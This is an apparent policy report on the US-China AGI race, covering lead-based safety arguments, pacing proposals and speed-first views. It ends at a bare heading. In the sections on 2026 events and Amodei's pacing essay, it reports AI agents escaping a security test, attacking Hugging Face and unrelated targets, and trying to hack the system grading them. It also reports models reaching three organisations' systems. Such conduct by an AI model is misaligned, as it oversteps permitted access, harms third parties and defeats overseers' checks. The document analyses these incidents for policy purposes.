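# Can the United States win the AGI race and keep AI safe?

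## What winning, the medium term and a safety guarantee mean here

Many American officials and AI developers believe that the United States can win a race with China to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the medium term and still guarantee that the result is safe. AGI is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Superintelligence is AI that does this work far better than the best people. The American competitors are private companies, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

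Three terms in the claim are vague. "Winning" can mean finishing first by a week or dominating for a century, the "medium term" has no agreed end, and a "guarantee" can be anything from a published test result to a proof. Two people who agree on every fact about chips and models can still disagree about the claim because they define these terms differently.

### Some vocabulary

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train a model by using software to adjust a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model does well on its training tasks. Training requires compute, which is computing power, mostly from specialised chips. Companies also need compute to run finished models and to experiment with new ones.

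Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Developers do not write a model's behaviour by hand, so a model can do well in training and still pursue something they did not want. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a study of how a government-run AGI programme could limit its own risks, treats alignment as an open problem that researchers may not solve before AGI arrives. It cites Anthropic's statement that alignment could be anywhere from very easy to impossible.

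Recursive self-improvement is AI doing a growing share of the work of building its successors. A model writes code and runs experiments for the next model, which is better at both and so does more of the work on the one after that. Progress speeds up as human researchers' hours stop limiting it. The start of this loop already exists. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that models could hardly write one sensible line of code four years earlier and now write most of the code that the major AI companies produce.

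Pacing means deliberately improving frontier AI more slowly than possible, without stopping development or use. Unlike in a pause, companies keep training models, but they take the time to test and correct what they have. Jasmine Wang coined the term at OpenAI, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter that Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the company's safety committees just after it fired them.

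### Winning

In the plainest sense, the United States wins if an American developer builds AGI before any Chinese one does. But people disagree about what AGI is, so the race has no agreed finish line. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) defines AGI as systems at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains, and adds in the same sentence that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The added clause describes something close to superintelligence, which could come well after the first system that matches people.

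*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, also uses no single definition of AGI. Most of its definitions share the idea of a system that performs a general range of valuable tasks at or above human level, with some autonomy. Others divide progress towards AGI into levels. *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, an early-2025 memo to the president from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology-policy think tank, takes this approach and predicted that the next level would arrive within that year. If AGI comes in levels, a country could be first to reach one level and second to reach the next.

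Being first to build AGI is also worth little by itself. If an American company built it in March 2028 and a Chinese company did so in June, the United States would have won by this definition, but with a lead of only three months. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a plan that covers only winning the race is insufficient, because the winner must still deal with sabotage and military threats and decide how to use its advantage.

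A more demanding definition of winning is a durable lead, in which American models stay ahead by a year or more. A country's lead is how far its best models are ahead of another country's, usually measured in the months the other country needs to match them. Months are a convenient unit, but the improvement they represent depends on the speed of progress. If progress becomes three times as fast, a six-month lead covers as much improvement as an eighteen-month lead did before.

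The durable lead is the reading that ties winning to safety, because a country that is ahead could use the time for safety work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Using a lead this way is called spending it, and the follower catches up in the meantime. If China keeps its pace, the United States would need to start eighteen months ahead to spend six months on safety and still be a year ahead. If it started only six months ahead, spending six months on safety would use up its whole lead.

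The most ambitious meaning of winning is the power to set terms for others. The Special Competitive Studies Project appears to mean this when it promises "dominance for the next century". This definition requires a separate argument that better models would give a country power over other states. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI would do so. He expects neither a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear state nor a perfect defence against one, because neither could be tested in real conditions and such a state can hide, randomise and disconnect its forces. If he is right, even a country with an enormous economic and conventional military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

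In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) also asks which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a marginal advantage in a frontier model turns into military domination. Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre, whose work the RAND collection's editors cite, count five races between the United States and China, so there may be no single race to win. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks that even if an American lead proved decisive, its holders would have to use it without violence, without ending their adversaries' sovereignty and without provoking retaliation, which may be impossible.

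### The medium term

The medium term here runs from late 2026 to about 2031. It has to be long enough for AGI to arrive on the forecasts that drive the race, and then to see whether a lead lasts. Hastings-Woodhouse reported in 2025 that many people in the industry expected AI competitive with humans in every cognitive domain before the end of the decade. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, forecast AI capable of most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027. If these forecasts are roughly right, a year's lead will have held or failed by 2031. Evidence from 2026 cannot confirm or refute a claim that dominance will last a century.

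The time horizon also limits which safety methods can help. A method for making AGI safe that will not be ready until 2040 does not help a country that could build AGI in 2029, unless the country waits.

### A safety guarantee

The weakest thing that people call a guarantee is a duty to run tests and disclose the results. The United States had a version of this under President Biden's 2023 executive order. A company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to notify the government, outline how it would reduce the hazards, and share the results of tests meant to draw out dangerous behaviour. But the order never required companies to run any specific evaluation or report any particular capability, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The companies' own safety frameworks had a similar gap at the time. Only xAI's named the benchmarks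 it would use for dangerous capabilities, and xAI had not settled which scores would trigger a response.

Better-drafted rules would close some of these gaps but leave the deeper weakness that a company can comply fully by running every required test and publishing the results, however alarming. Adding a power to block models helps. Anthropic's public policy chief, Sarah Heck, asked for a testing law with that power over models that "prove to be unsafe", as Berkowitz reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026). That wording still leaves the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop the model, and immature tests may not show that a dangerous model is unsafe.

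A strong safety guarantee, the standard used here, is documented evidence, checked by outsiders, that the chance of catastrophe from a model is below a stated level. It shifts the burden of proof to developers. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes much of the process for a government project. At fixed checkpoints, developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough to continue. A team separate from the people managing the risks would estimate the probability of catastrophe each time, and a board with legal authority could refuse permission to continue. For private companies, embedded evaluators, who are safety assessors with employee-like access, could provide the outside check.

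The stated level of risk needs a defined scope, such as one model or a series of models. If the risks are independent, a 1% chance of catastrophe per model becomes about 9.6% over ten models, and a 0.1% chance becomes about 1%. How much total risk to tolerate is a political question, but so far the tendency has been to leave it to developers. In its AI risk framework, NIST, the federal standards agency, recommends that companies determine their own risk tolerances.

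Nobody can yet measure such probabilities well. Hastings-Woodhouse calls the science of evaluating AI models nascent, and an estimate of 0.1% based on weak tests is unreliable. This is a reason to doubt that anyone can meet the standard soon, but a poor reason to lower it, because a developer who cannot tell whether the risk is nearer 0.1% or 10% has not guaranteed safety.

Mathematical proof would be stronger still, but no frontier developer offers it. To prove that a model will never cause a catastrophe, someone would have to define catastrophe mathematically, describe exactly the people, software and institutions the model will meet, and then reason about an enormous number of weights that no person chose. Engineers can prove narrower things, such as that containment software follows its specification, and such proofs could form part of a safety case. Even developers who think safe AI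 is achievable promise only low risk. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the right choices can make the risks very small but never exactly zero. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts more than he argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, which is why this report asks for outside evidence and a number.

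### From a Manhattan Project to calls for a slowdown

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China, sent Congress its annual report on 19 November 2024. The first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission attached two specific requests, neither of which concerned safety. It asked Congress to let the executive branch sign broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and to direct the secretary of defense to give items in the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, which puts an order ahead of others in a supplier's queue. All 12 commissioners, from both parties, voted to approve the report.

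Congress did not create such a programme, and the companies kept developing AI. In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, about a third of them from OpenAI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They warned that AI capabilities could accelerate until no one could understand or control the systems, and that competitive pressure kept each company and country from slowing down alone. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that an agent (an AI system that acts on its own over many steps) had escaped a security test and tried to hack the AI company Hugging Face, as Cameron reported in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (2026).

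Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 records of its own tests only after OpenAI's disclosure. It found that its models had reached the systems of three real organisations, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). Two of the three had not noticed. The timing of the review shows how much voluntary reporting depends on a company deciding to check its own records.

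In September an Anthropic employee resigned publicly, warning of possible doom, and on 12 September the heads of the leading companies backed a slowdown within nine hours of one another. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Amodei published the pacing essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time and that Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, endorsed it an hour later. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct at 7 p.m., but the four had not agreed on what "slow" meant.

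David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, it would show the whole effort was an attempt to capture their regulators. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei was proposing a law with five principles, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

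### Four views

People hold four competing views. Amodei and others think a lead makes safety possible, so the United States should stay ahead and use its lead to be careful. Sacks and others think speed must come first, because a country that slows down lets less scrupulous adversaries catch up. A third group thinks racing defeats its own purpose. Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that rivalry drives companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences grow as AI becomes more capable. The fourth view is that deployment, the use of AI throughout a country's economy and armed forces, matters more than having the most advanced models. Bauschard comes close to this view in asking why people treat model capabilities as decisive and give less attention to manufacturing, energy and engineering talent.

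Much of the disagreement is about facts. People disagree about how large the American advantage in compute is, how many months Chinese models trail, and how much they depend on American ones. If the gap is small, the United States has little room to slow down for safety. People also disagree about how much money and time safety requires. The case for skipping it to stay ahead is weak if it takes weeks, but no plausible lead is long enough if it takes years. Other disputed questions are whether safety work can keep up once AI does much of the research, whether American companies would hold to a safe pace when they lose customers by doing so, and whether China would respond to American restraint with restraint of its own or by speeding up.

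## The view that a lead makes safety possible

Many people who fear an AI catastrophe also want the United States to stay well ahead of China. They see no conflict, because they think a country can afford to be careful only when nobody is close behind it. Their argument has four steps:

1. A close race pushes everyone to cut corners. A company that spends three months testing a model may lose its place to one that spends none, and a government may hold back from regulating for fear of falling behind.
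2. A large lead relieves that pressure, because the leader can slow down and still be ahead afterwards.
3. The leader can spend the time it has gained on safety, by testing its models, fixing them and working on alignment.
4. The leader can then bargain from strength, because a rival that knows it will not win has a reason to accept a deal.

The argument also depends on whether American companies, Washington and Beijing would choose to do the safety research and sign the agreements that a lead is supposed to make possible. Its advocates have written much more about how to get a lead than about who would decide to use it for safety.

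### From *Situational Awareness* to the entente

The best-known early version is in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner compares a two-month lead with a two-year one. The lead matters most during an "intelligence explosion", a period of recursive self-improvement so fast that years of progress take months. He expects that with a two-month lead, the United States would race through this period without any caution, for fear that China would reach superintelligence first. With a two-year lead, it could "cash in" part of the lead by delaying for six months at a critical moment to get more assurance of safety, or by moving a large share of its compute from making models more capable to alignment research. With a two-month lead, the same six-month delay would leave the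 United States four months behind if China kept its pace.

Aschenbrenner thought it fanciful to rely on a treaty instead. If a lead of a few months would be decisive, he argued, a country could break the treaty in secret and win before anyone responded. Cheating was less dangerous under the nuclear arms control of the 1980s, because each superpower kept thousands of warheads and a few more could not have changed the balance much. He therefore proposed offering China a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety norms and limits on the spread of dangerous systems. His model was the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which states gave up the bomb in exchange for help with civilian nuclear technology.

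Aschenbrenner's belief that months could be decisive also makes the plan harder to carry out. A president who shared it would find every month of delay alarming, even with a long lead. He also did not think the United States could count on having one. He expected China to build power plants and data centres faster, and to steal the research that kept American companies ahead unless they greatly improved their security.

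Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment for making them. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better by giving up the competition and accepting the same offer. Amodei compared this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s for sharing civilian nuclear technology, and hoped it might lead to an "eternal 1991" in which democracies keep the upper hand.

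The entente includes a version of the final bargain but leaves out the safety work that is supposed to come before it. Amodei wanted democracies to set the terms so that they could keep authoritarian states from overpowering them and prevent human rights abuses inside those states. He did not give time for alignment research as a reason. Amodei and Matt Pottinger, who was deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, had a similar emphasis in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), which told the incoming administration that it could establish a "historic advantage" for the free world.

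### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published on 14 May, quantifies the lead. It describes two ways the competition could look in 2028, when the company expects there to be AI with the abilities of a "country of geniuses in a data center".

In the good scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. When an American company releases a model with a major new ability in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Much of the world economy runs on American AI, and American defenders have made it harder for Chinese hackers to get into American networks and stay there.

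In the bad scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, and China deploys them faster across its economy and armed forces. Its hackers have gained further access to critical infrastructure in the United States and most other countries, and Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, adequate AI from their data centres to much of the developing world.

Anthropic thinks policy will decide between these two outcomes. It says Chinese developers have the talent, energy and data they need but too little compute, and that they stay close partly by getting American chips despite export controls, which are government limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad. It says they also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it gains some of the stronger model's abilities.

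The paper therefore asks for three policies. The first is to close gaps in export controls, including smuggling, weak rules on chipmaking equipment and the use of American chips in foreign data centres. Chinese companies can rent those chips because the law restricts selling chips but not providing remote access to them. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to change this, but the Senate had not passed the bill when Anthropic published the paper. The second is to restrict Chinese access to American models and deter distillation, for example by making it clearly illegal and helping American companies share information about it. The third is to promote exports of American AI, so that Chinese suppliers have less of a presence abroad. If the loopholes are closed, Anthropic thinks it may be possible to "lock in" the lead of 12 to 24 months.

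Safety is a small part of the case. Anthropic expects a neck-and-neck race to make companies in both countries release models sooner, without careful testing, and to make governments reluctant to regulate. But most of its evidence is that Chinese developers are less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, used a common jailbreaking technique (a way of getting round a model's refusals) on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These findings are good reasons to prefer that an American company reach a dangerous capability first, but they are weak evidence that close races cause carelessness, because American companies built their models in the same race. Stronger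 evidence would be that American testing got worse as Chinese models narrowed the gap, but the paper gives none.

The paper also contains no plan to slow down. The long lead gives democracies "breathing room" to set rules and norms, but nobody in the good scenario uses the lead to hold back a model until it is safer.

### The plan to burn the lead

*Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the forecasting group AI Futures by Nick Marsh, a visiting fellow at the AI safety research centre Constellation, sorts strategies for AGI into four plans. Plan B, or "burn the lead", is for a world in which the US government takes AGI seriously but has no strong agreement with China. The government and the developers that cooperate with it would build a lead of at least a year, partly by sabotaging projects that don't cooperate, such as Chinese ones. They would build the most capable AGIs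 they could still control, then use up the lead by having those systems do alignment research.

Automating alignment research matters because a one-year lead is short. If AI systems worked ten times as fast as human researchers, they could do ten years' work in that year. They would have to be capable enough to make real progress on alignment, but not so capable that people couldn't control them without first solving it. Nobody knows whether that range of capability exists or how wide it is.

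A country that merely stays ahead would use the same AGIs to build more powerful successors. It might keep its twelve-month lead all the way to superintelligence without solving the alignment problem. Under Plan B, the country could reach superintelligence with almost no lead, and the plan would still have worked if the country had learned how to make superintelligence safe. Officials who judge success by the size of the lead over China would therefore think Plan B was failing just when it was being carried out properly.

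Marsh's first choice is Plan A, a verifiable agreement between the United States and China to slow down, rather than Plan B. The existential risk from a takeover by AI or people would be about half as high under Plan A, Marsh estimates, though this is a judgement and not a calculation. Marsh worries most about how a race under Plan B would end. The United States could impose its will on everyone else, or hand control early to AI systems that might be misaligned. China could foresee either and escalate, perhaps to a world war. The two countries could instead reach a late deal, but it would be harder to verify after years of chip production. The secrecy of such a race would also make it easier for leaders to amass power.

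Plans C and D leave the race to private companies, where the leading company is either somewhat concerned about alignment or not concerned at all. Marsh ranks both below Plan B and thinks one of them is the most likely outcome.

### Amodei's turn to pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei recalls that when an open letter called for a pause in AI development in 2023, he thought a pause made little sense because he didn't see what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. He compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in these ways, so researchers can study the problem directly, and Amodei calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

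This is a sensible reply to the 2023 proposal. But if time for safety work is most useful when models are close to being dangerous, the leader should slow down late in the race, which is when slowing down looks riskiest to anyone worried about China.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing course. The first was that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026, mainly through recursive self-improvement, and he feared it could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI. The second was the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. In his account, a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was small, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked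 computers, and do perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

He proposed three steps, not necessarily in strict order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company takes in a team of them on a lasting basis. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step alone and at once.
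2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

The evaluators make the rest possible, since a company that slows down needs to know that its competitors are doing the same.

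The willingness to use time for safety is new since the May paper, but the desire for a longer lead remains. Bauschard reports that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by the amount of the lead that American companies have over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. But Amodei also hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities, and in May his own company said the American lead was "at least several months". A lead of several months is too short for a delay of that length, so either the lead has to grow or China has to slow down as well.

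Amodei's proposals would do some of both. In his September essay, he asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*) and to act against smuggling and remote access to data centres. Global coordination, if it worked, would slow China with its consent. In his November sequel, Amodei still wanted to maintain export controls and still rejected a pause, because he thought it was infeasible, would give up great benefits and could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

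Amodei thinks the United States could take part in coordinated pacing without losing its lead. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, gives the fullest argument for this. Parrack thinks the real American advantage is having about nine times China's compute, rather than having models that are a few months ahead. The United States could use some of those months for safety and security, then match China's research speed with a fraction of its own compute, or devote more compute to research than China does and pull away again.

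Parrack also doubts that hurrying saves much time. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A steadier pace might have avoided some of that, although nobody knows how much of the delay haste caused. If China can steal model weights or distil American models, it can erase much of the American lead very quickly, so some of the time the lead provides would have to go towards security.

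### Who would decide to spend it

All these plans require someone to give up months of progress when those months seem most valuable. Marsh assigns this to a government that does not yet take AGI seriously enough to do it. Amodei assigns it to companies and governments together, and Anthropic's May paper does not specify who should do it.

A national lead also relieves less of the competitive pressure on a company than the argument suggests. Suppose that American models are two years ahead of Chinese ones but OpenAI is only three weeks ahead of Google. OpenAI can ignore China for a while, but it will still lose customers if it delays a release by two months. Even in Anthropic's good scenario, several companies share the frontier, all of them American. A longer lead over China would not reduce the competition between them, which is why Amodei's second step matters so much. He concedes in the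 November essay that although a leading company can pull others towards safer practices, being ahead also accelerates the whole field.

Events up to September 2026 give the argument limited support. The United States was already ahead, yet its companies sped up over the summer. Amodei's reasons for pacing were that acceleration and a serious incident, neither of which is related to a longer lead. His defenders can fairly answer that American executives would have been much less likely to call for a slowdown if Chinese models had been level with theirs. If so, a lead may be necessary for caution but not sufficient.

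### Bargaining from strength

Anthropic thinks safety talks with China will go best when the United States has a large advantage. China's first response to the pacing essay was hostile. Stan reports that China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that the United States wants "technological hegemony" in AI. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei is openly trying to slow China down and widen the American lead while accepting that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation.

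Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib wants Washington to be ready to use threats, but to aim for a mutual deal. *Situational Awareness*, by contrast, describes a settlement that China accepts because it has already lost.

Marsh points out that a bigger American lead gives China more reason to negotiate but also makes racing more attractive to the United States. A bigger lead could help if China is the reluctant side, but if both sides already want an agreement, it could shrink the range of terms both would accept. For this reason, Marsh is unsure whether export controls do more good than harm, and says opinions within AI Futures differ.

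Some cooperation has come without a lead of 12 to 24 months. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But a hotline doesn't require either country to slow down, so it is only weak evidence that the two could agree on the pace of AI development.

### The commercial interest

Anthropic stands to gain from much of what it proposes. Chip controls limit its Chinese competitors' compute, a crackdown on distillation makes it harder to copy its models cheaply, and export promotion helps it find customers. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance, responded to the pacing essay by pointing out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down, and that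 it was preparing to sell shares to the public while advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but doubts that the industry should police itself.

Critics have suspected different motives. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), an attack on the entente, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark raised the possibility that the call for "scaling quickly" was a self-serving way to avoid regulation. Two years later Sacks suggested that the companies wanted regulation so they could capture the regulators. Either suspicion could be right about a particular proposal, but a theory of Anthropic's motives that fits both racing and slowing down does little to explain either.

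Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, that it let in embedded evaluators before any law required them, and that it would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. The evaluators are the most persuasive evidence, because they could embarrass the company and outsiders can see whether they are there. A speed limit that bound Anthropic as well as its competitors would be stronger evidence. Neither would show that the chip controls are wise, since the controls do Anthropic little harm and hurt Chinese developers much more. The case for the controls has to rest on how much they lengthen the American lead and how the United States uses the time.

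## The view that speed must come first

The White House and much of the American technology industry doubt the catastrophes that Amodei warns about and are more afraid that the United States could lose to China by regulating itself. They object to new limits, such as approval before release or an agreed limit on the speed of development, but few of them object to safety work itself.

### The White House's case

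The White House's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race* (2025), is the fullest official statement of this view. In its introduction, Sacks, Marco Rubio and the science adviser Michael Kratsios write that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. They compare the contest to the space race, and Rubio called winning it "non-negotiable" when the White House (2025) announced the plan. The White House argues that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", so the plan directs federal agencies to find regulations that hinder AI and change or repeal them, and to consider a state's AI laws when deciding where to send AI funding.

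President Trump took the same view of the calls for a slowdown. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters on 13 September 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He said guardrails were possible, but that "negative forces" were bringing up things that would not happen.

Congress has not always supported the administration's approach. In 2025 the administration tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, failed to advance a compromise, Construction Dive reported. The Senate removed the proposed ban after advocates of states' rights and children's online safety objected, according to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*.

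Despite its commitment to speed, the administration has not always put it first either. In June 2026, on security grounds, it asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6 and made Anthropic suspend access to two models, as Axios reported in *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Sacks, by then an outside adviser, objected that the country would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril".

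### The danger of a Chinese lead

In June 2026, Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months and warned that overregulation could lose it (Moriarty, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, 2026). In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best public American models in blind tests of front-end coding at roughly 40% lower cost. Sacks responded that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and a push for federal approval of models, and that "this is how you lose the AI race" (Axios, *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, 2026).

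The best point for this argument is that American rules bind only American companies. Once a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run it, so holding back an equally capable American model does little to keep the capability from criminals. But holding back the American model can still prevent accidents with it.

Kimi K3 is weak evidence that regulation was causing the United States to lose its lead. Congress had passed no approval law, and Anthropic had proposed one only five weeks earlier. The June delays were real, but Moonshot must have started work on Kimi K3 well before them.

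Sacks's account of AI progress also makes a Chinese lead look less dangerous. In an August 2025 post, reproduced in New Savanna's *David Sacks on the current state of AI* (2025), he argued that leading models were clustering around similar performance and that companies kept overtaking one another. He wrote that this should not happen if one model could rapidly improve itself and leave the rest behind. He welcomed this because he feared a merger of corporate and state power more than runaway AI.

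If he is right, a country that falls three months behind can catch up. It might lose customers and some military advantage in the meantime, but it could still lead in the long term. A small lead becomes decisive only if progress is explosive, and explosive progress also makes it more likely that developers lose control. People who fear a narrow Chinese lead therefore cannot easily dismiss the danger of losing control.

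### Selling chips to China

Some opponents of safety rules also want to sell China advanced chips. In July 2025 the administration reversed itself and let Nvidia and AMD sell AI chips there, as *White House Resets U.S. AI Policy* describes. The Action Plan, released the same month and reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), describes denying adversaries advanced compute as "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security" and proposes new controls on components of chipmaking machines.

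The sales are meant to keep China dependent on American technology. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC that July that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to the American technology stack. If they write their software for Nvidia's chips, switching to Huawei's becomes expensive, and Huawei earns less money to improve its chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued that export controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected market.

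This plan could work if China's government let its companies choose which chips to buy. But the government has heard American officials explain the plan, and has every reason to keep paying for domestic chips while its AI developers use Nvidia's. Dependence also gives Washington leverage only if it is willing to stop the sales, and chips already sold would keep working. Meanwhile, the sales reduce the American advantage in compute. It is hard to believe both that the American lead is too small to spend a few weeks on testing and that the United States can safely sell China what it most lacks.

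### Rules that favour incumbents

Vice President Vance said in Paris in February 2025 that onerous regulation would "unfairly benefit incumbents" and paralyse a promising technology. An audit costs about the same for a large company as for a small one, so it is a minor expense for the large one. Erick Erickson makes this argument in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column that he says Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote with only a few edits from him. Liability, unlike the cost of an audit, grows with what a product does.

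The argument is strong against rules that cover every AI company, and against fifty different sets of state rules. It is weaker against rules for frontier models alone, because a company that can pay to train one can pay for an audit. Sacks has a better objection when he questions the independence of METR, an evaluation group that Amodei named as a possible embedded evaluator, because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. That is a reason to have the government choose the evaluators, or to have evaluators publish what they find, rather than to do without them.

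Delay also costs developers money. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who worked on the Action Plan, points out that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors match it. "Every week of delay is eating into the narrow window," he writes in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes. This is a stronger argument for quick reviews with known deadlines than for no reviews. Investors and executives made a similar point to Axios in June, asking for rules instead of case-by-case decisions.

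Sacks would rely on the companies and the courts. He replied to Anthropic and OpenAI that they are the frontier and can simply agree not to build superintelligence, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He told them to stop pretending that they needed antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel", and to stop asking for an approval process that overrides product liability.

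Within about a week, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow AI down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they built the complaint from the companies' public statements. The suit may fail, but it shows that the companies did not invent the legal risk. A company that slows down alone avoids that risk because it has made no agreement, but it may lose its customers to competitors that don't slow down.

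Liability has support outside Sacks's camp. Josh Marshall, no admirer of Sacks, calls it a key issue in Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* (2026), because big technology companies have long left other people to bear the harm their products cause. Liability works best when a court can trace the harm and the company can afford to compensate the victims. No company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, so the threat of a lawsuit does too little to deter companies from risking one. The White House's support for liability is also uncertain, because the Action Plan orders a review of Federal Trade Commission investigations that began under President Biden, to check that none relies on a view of liability that would hold AI back too much.

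### Learning by building

Huang wants the United States to move "as fast as we can" without releasing unsafe products, according to the Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown* (2026). *黄仁勋发声* (龙, 2026), an article for a Chinese financial news site, reports his speech at the All-In Summit, a technology conference. In the speech, he described recursive self-improvement as a set of reasonable engineering methods, including reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and synthetic data. He said a company can use these methods internally as long as it evaluates and tests the product before release.

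Engineers have made many technologies safer by building them, seeing what fails and fixing it. Amodei himself has called current models a gold mine for alignment research, which supports Huang on this point.

The incidents of 2026 show the method's limits. OpenAI's agent attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a check before release would have come too late. Anthropic's models reached the systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed. Developers can learn from a failure only if somebody detects it and the damage is small enough to recover from, and both become less certain as models grow more capable.

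### Forecasts that failed

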